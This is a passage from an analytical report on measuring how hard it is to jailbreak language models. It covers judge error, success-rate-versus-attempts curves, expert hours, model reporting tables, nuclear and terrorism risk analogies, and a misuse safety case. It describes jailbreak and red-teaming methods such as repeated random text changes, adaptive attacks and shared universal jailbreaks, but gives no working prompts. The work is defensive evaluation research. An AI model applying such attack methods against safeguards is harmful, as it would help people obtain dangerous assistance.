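The automated judge's errors make the results for biology uncertain. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of safe answers, too few to push a useless jailbreak past a 75% threshold. But it missed 24% of harmful answers overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of the harmful answers to every biological jailbreak, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% and fail. The misses cannot be that evenly spread, since ten biological jailbreaks passed on the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of passing biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence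 than it appears in the table.

The leaderboard's largest gap is that it omits attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded them as too expensive to run across so many candidates, but note that they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models on which the search found nothing. The July edition also predates Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

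### Expert hours

Testers such as the UK AI Security Institute also report how many hours of expert work a jailbreak took. This measure includes the time experts spend thinking between attempts, which a count of queries leaves out, and it does not change when a company changes its prices.

If a search finds no jailbreak, the 3/n rule gives a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. In the first large test of Anthropic's filters, participants spent about 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a constant rate, each would take at least 1,570 hours of similar work on average. But an estimated 183 active participants worked only about 26 hours each. One expert working for 1,570 hours would learn more from earlier failures than many people each starting afresh.

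Hours are also hard to compare because attackers differ in skill. In the FAR.AI tests, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. An hour spent testing this expert's candidates could therefore produce 12 to 26 times as many universal jailbreaks as an hour spent on random ones. Software adds to the difference, since an expert with an automated attack can make thousands of attempts in the time another person takes to write a few by hand.

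A figure in hours is therefore useful mainly for comparing models that the same team has attacked with the same tools. Even then, the order of the attacks matters, because a team that has broken one model may reuse the idea on the next.

### Every measure depends on the attacks tried

Whether testers count attempts, dollars or hours, the result depends on the attacks they used. In Feng and colleagues' data on Llama 3.1 8B, random changes needed 484 attempts per request to reach 95% success, and rewritten requests needed 320. Text from a trained model reached 94.4% within 20 attempts and 96.4% within 50. A different judge scored this last attack, but it usually recorded fewer successes than the judge used for the other two.

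An attacker can use whichever method takes the least effort, so the smallest effort any tester has needed is the most informative figure. It is an upper limit on what an equally skilled and equipped attacker would need, and further testing can only lower it. A jailbreak that took a team 1,000 hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy. If a new method makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, an attacker needs about a tenth as many attempts to reach a given success rate, even if the model and its safeguards have not changed.

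Testers often miss such methods because they attack a new defence with old tools, as the earlier tests of 12 published defences showed. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the warning signs their models detect could write attacks without those signs. Their cost multipliers come from existing attacks, so the protection against such an attacker may be much smaller.

Running several different attacks, including at least one that adapts to the defence, makes a surprise less likely but does not rule one out. None of these measures shows how many people would be willing to make the effort, which the next section covers.

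### What a useful report would contain

A curve of success rate against number of attempts is the best basis for a report, because readers can find the success rate at any tested number of attempts, or the number of attempts needed for any rate the attack reached. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing this curve along with the definition of success, the stopping rule and any help the attack gets from other models. They also recommend sending the original requests, without the jailbreak, the same number of times to separate the effect of the jailbreak from that of repetition.

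The judge needs similar care. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests and put every apparent success through a second, independent check. The example below uses invented results for an imaginary model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version 3.2 through the public service, 1–14 September 2026; account bans switched off |
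| Attack | Random text changes, without using earlier answers; the most successful of four attacks tried, one of them adaptive |
| Requests | 400 requests about cyberattacks, which the testers did not use to develop the attack |
| Judge | A program flagged answers and two people confirmed each success; the attack continued after a false alarm |
| Missed successes | People found 2 harmful answers among 1,000 that the program had passed |
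| Distinct attempts | For the median request, 98% of the answers were different |
| Comparison | The original requests, sent 1,000 times each, succeeded on 22% |
| Success at 1 attempt | 1.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Success at 10 attempts | 8.3% (7% to 10%) |
| Success at 100 attempts | 36% (32% to 39%) |
| Success at 1,000 attempts | 66% (61% to 70%) |
| Largest number tested | 1,000 attempts per request; no forecast beyond that |
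| Effort to prepare the attack | 60 hours by two experienced testers, and $4,000 in computing |

The intervals account for the choice of requests and the randomness of the answers, but not for the possibility of a better attack. If someone finds one, the testers should publish a new dated curve and keep the old one, so that readers can tell whether the model became weaker or the attacks became stronger. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining the entries into a single score, because that would hide which ones had changed.

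## Whether a probability target can be set against attackers

Some engineers design systems to meet probability targets for very rare disasters. The US Department of Defense requires that, before any US nuclear weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any one accident. A developer might want a similar target for a language model's safeguards, such as no more than one success in a million attacks.

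### What gives the nuclear figures meaning

Carl Walske, an assistant to the secretary of defense, introduced the wording in 1968, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Until then, it was often unclear whether a stated probability was for one weapon or for all of them, for a year or a lifetime, and whether it included the chance of the accident itself. Walske's second figure applies once an accident has happened, so designers can meet it without knowing how often bombers crash. Both figures cover only explosions caused by faulty components, with no input except a few specified signals.

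Nobody could confirm the figures by counting accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of an explosion is at most one in a million per accident would take three million accidents without an explosion (the 3/n rule), and the United States had recorded only a few dozen accidents and incidents by 1960. Designers therefore rely on physical features that should work in almost any accident. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause detonation. If a fire gets hot enough to threaten the barrier, one of those parts melts first and the weapon can no longer explode.

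Multiplying the failure rates of two safety subsystems that each fail one time in a thousand gives a combined rate of one in a million, provided that their failures are independent. In 1961, a bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, leaving a single switch to prevent an explosion. Multiplying the four failure rates would have badly understated the danger, because one event defeated three of the mechanisms. Later designs use subsystems that fail for different physical reasons, though Weaver notes that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

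The barrier has to let a genuine arming signal through, so it has a switch that opens only for one complex pattern. Designers chose that pattern because crashes, fires and lightning are extremely unlikely to produce it. An attacker, unlike lightning, might try one pattern after another or look for the weakest part of the barrier, and one who has obtained the pattern could open the switch on the first try. The same switch can therefore have a failure probability close to zero in an accident and close to one against a saboteur who knows the pattern.

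For this reason, separate measures deal with deliberate misuse. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) has one standard for accidents and another for deliberate, unauthorised arming or launch. The standard for deliberate acts gives no probability. Measures against such acts include coded locks, staff reliability checks and guards. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009) also requires controls against unauthorised access, intentional damage, misuse and theft, and calls its standards "qualitative".

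The separation is incomplete because the accident conditions include a bullet or missile strike, which could be deliberate. But the criterion still covers only how the weapon behaves after it is hit, not the chance that somebody will fire at it.

### The argument against a target

The argument that no such target makes sense for safeguards has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probability of failure requires a distribution of inputs, which describes how often each input occurs.
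2. An attacker chooses inputs in response to the defence.
3. So a safeguard has no probability of failure under attack unless someone makes assumptions about the attackers.

The first premise is true of most safeguards, because they fail on some inputs and not others. It would be false if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, were below some limit for every possible input. A developer could then state that limit without knowing which inputs would arrive. No one has shown a usefully low limit of this kind for a language model, and some jailbreaks work almost every time.

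The defender can also supply the randomness. If a lock has a random six-digit code and allows ten guesses, an attacker who knows nothing about the code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it, whatever order they guess in. This assumes the code hasn't leaked. A language model's answers are also partly random, but this gives much weaker protection because the attacker chooses the wording.

The second premise fits some attackers better than others. A person who types one harmful question and gives up when refused is not responding to the defence, and neither is a Best-of-N program, which ignores refusals. Testers can sample the inputs of both. The premise is clearly true of adaptive attackers, such as those who broke most of the 12 published defences.

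The conclusion follows for adaptive attackers, but it is weaker than it may appear, because the nuclear figures also rest on assumptions about the accidents a weapon might meet. Fires do not get hotter when designers improve the insulation, but people switch to other jailbreaks when a developer blocks one. A change to a safeguard can therefore make the assumptions about inputs used to assess it wrong.

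### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a set of methods that engineers had developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. A common formula was

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

In 2008, a National Research Council committee objected that terrorists observe defences and adapt to them. It recommended modelling terrorists' decisions instead of asking experts to estimate how likely each attack was.

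In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the experts' probabilities. They held that a probability is always a degree of belief, based on what the analyst knows. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack given the present defences and revise the estimate when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the risk of an earthquake.

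They also argued that the alternative to numbers is often vague language. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later said he had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, much higher than the State Department had understood. The other analysts who had agreed on the phrase had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that estimating an attack's likelihood can change that likelihood. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker sees the ranking and always picks the middle one. The attacks the defender considers most likely will then never happen. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will come true.

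Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may still know more than the defender. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, a defender relying on a simple analysis would put all the protection on B.

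But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, they use B. Otherwise they try A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting both saves 576,000. A developer faces the same choice between blocking one known jailbreak completely and making every jailbreak somewhat less effective. Making every jailbreak less effective becomes more valuable if attackers can test jailbreaks before using them.

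Past success rates can also be misleading. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both groups, and A looks about four times as dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only that row will defend against A. If the new defences push everybody towards B, the success rate for each group will roughly double. A company could misread its logs in the same way if skilled attackers happened to favour one kind of jailbreak.

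*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox's reply to further criticism from Ezell, adds that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. It also describes an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises. Simple models came close to the system's target of 80% accuracy, largely by predicting that present conditions would continue, but their design meant they missed every new outbreak of conflict. A forecast that safeguards will hold next month because they held this month could have an equally good record until somebody found a universal jailbreak.

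Ezell and colleagues are right that analysts can revise a probability when the defences change, but this does not answer the objection about hidden knowledge. They concede that it is almost impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence. However, Brown and Cox themselves use probabilities to solve their example with two attacks. Unlike the simple analysis, they first ask what the attacker can learn. Where the defender cannot know this, they recommend considering a range of possible probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Their examples are therefore strong evidence against using a single probability of attack that ignores the attacker's information, but much weaker evidence against using probabilities defined for an attacker with specified knowledge and abilities.

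### Fixing the attacker's budget

A developer can state the chance that an attacker with a given budget will succeed, and separately estimate how many attackers have that budget. The chance of success resembles the nuclear criterion for a given accident, and testers can measure it by attacking the model themselves. The simplest version is ASR@N, which counts the budget in attempts. A fuller description would include the attacker's skill, tools and access to known jailbreaks. Estimating the number of attackers requires a judgement about people, and Brown and Cox's objections apply most strongly to that estimate.

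A target could then read: "An attacker with 1,000 attempts, using any method known to our testers, succeeds on no more than 10% of requests." The earlier Beta curve, with α = 0.3, β = 30 and a per-query failure rate of about 1%, is far from meeting this target, because the attacker succeeds on 65.5% of requests within 1,000 attempts. If α stayed the same, the developer would have to cut the per-query failure rate to about 0.013%, nearly 80 times lower.

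Suppose 1,021 people attack this model in a year, and each wants help with one request from the same mix. Most give up after ten attempts, a few are persistent, and one has a large automated system.

| Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.3% | 83 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 65.5% | 13 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 91.3% | 0.9 |

About 97 of the attackers succeed. Casual attackers make 8% of the attempts but account for 86% of those who succeed, so the estimate depends most on how many casual attackers there are. With 2,000 casual attackers, about 180 attackers would succeed in total. With ten large automated systems instead of one, about 105 would.

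The table assumes that attackers work alone. Suppose the person with the automated system succeeds and posts a jailbreak that works reliably on 75% of requests. If the other 1,020 people copy it, at least 765 of them succeed, and the total rises about eightfold. Even a one-in-ten chance of such a post would raise the expected total from 97 to about 164. The per-query failure rate the developer measured before release would be the same with or without the post.

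The number of successes is also a poor guide to harm. Many people who obtain dangerous instructions could not carry them out, or would never try. Suppose, for illustration, that a success leads to a serious attack one time in 100,000 for a casual attacker, one time in 1,000 for a persistent one, and one time in ten for the attacker with the automated system. The expected number of serious attacks is about 0.105 a year. The attacker with the automated system accounts for 87% of those expected attacks, but less than 1% of the expected successes.

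A developer who counted only successes could choose the wrong fix. Halving p on every request would cut the number of successes from 97 to about 58, but it would reduce the expected number of serious attacks by only 4%, because the best-equipped attacker would still succeed 89% of the time. Using account bans to limit that attacker to 1,000 attempts would hardly change the number of successes, but it would reduce the expected number of serious attacks by about a quarter.

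Attackers with large jailbreaking budgets are not necessarily the most able to do harm. Sharing a jailbreak is most dangerous when it reaches someone who already has everything else needed for an attack. For example, one of the 1,000 casual attackers might be a trained chemist with no patience for rewording requests. If this person's successful jailbreaks also led to a serious attack one time in ten, their chance of carrying one out would be 0.8% when working alone and at least 7.5% with the shared jailbreak.

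### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) develop this approach for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds that apply to misuse. The developer argues either that the model lacks the ability to help with serious harm, or that it has the ability but safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. Clymer and colleagues' example is of the second kind.

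They measure the attacker's budget in time. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. A red team of paid testers, acting as attackers, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an answer from the same model without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against time spent.

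When one of these testers would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds time to their score. It lets them continue because a ban would leave less time for finding jailbreaks. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

The next step converts time into risk. The attackers in question are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage in a year is

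a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of projects a year, D is the average damage if one succeeds, f(t) describes how long people are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t for a whole project rather than one query. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer calculates the damage with the safeguarded model and subtracts the damage that would occur if the model did not exist.

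Safeguards enter the formula through p(t). If a novice needs r answers and could obtain Q a day from an unprotected model, the answers take r/Q days. Getting past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, which the developer estimates from the red team's curves. The novice then reaches the same chance of success later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Suppose experts expect 100 projects a year, each needing 50 answers from the model at two a day. Anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success. Without safeguards, a project takes 25 days, and if 40 people are willing to spend that long, two succeed each year. If the safeguards add 30 days and only ten people would continue for 55 days, expected successes fall to 0.5 a year. If 0.3 a year would have succeeded without the model, the safeguards reduce the successes the model adds from 1.7 a year to 0.2.

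The result depends heavily on how many people would persist. If 20 people rather than ten would continue for 55 days, the model adds 0.7 successes a year, three and a half times as many. Red-teaming can measure the extra 30 days, but not how many people would put up with them.

Clymer and colleagues would have the red team keep testing after release so that the estimate can be updated. The team may search the internet or buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated risk approaches the developer's limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is enough, the researchers simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects.

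### Objections to the safety case

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's six simplifying assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose figures that err towards overstating the risk. One assumption is that projects are independent, which stops being true when people share a jailbreak. The continuing search for public jailbreaks partly makes up for this. But the calculation also fixes the number of projects each year, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak does not attract more people. If news of a working jailbreak doubled the number of projects, the expected damage would also double, and the risk could pass the limit in less than three months.

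The safety case also requires red-team members to be more skilled than novices on average. After release, a far larger group can search for jailbreaks, and novices can copy whatever the best searchers publish. The average novice's skill then matters much less than that of the best person who publishes. Paying outsiders for jailbreaks would help, provided the best searchers would rather sell a jailbreak to the developer than post it.

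Restricting the calculation to novices leaves out the attackers who may do the most damage. The developer has to argue separately that the model adds no serious risk through anyone else. In the example, the evidence for this is expert judgement about tests of the model's abilities. In the illustration with 1,021 attackers, almost all of the expected harm came from attackers outside the casual majority.

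Brown and Cox's criticism applies to the number of projects and to people's willingness to work, because experts must estimate both from what the defender knows. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. That seems right for comparing safeguards, since an error in the number of projects scales the risk of each option equally. It is less convincing for deciding whether the risk is below a fixed limit, because the same error could reverse the answer. Pessimistic figures make a false assurance less likely, but the researchers warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

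The approach is weakest where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. The month allowed for a response helps only if novices need more than a month to finish. Clymer and colleagues leave faster routes to harm as an open problem. To stop those, a developer would have to prevent the first success.
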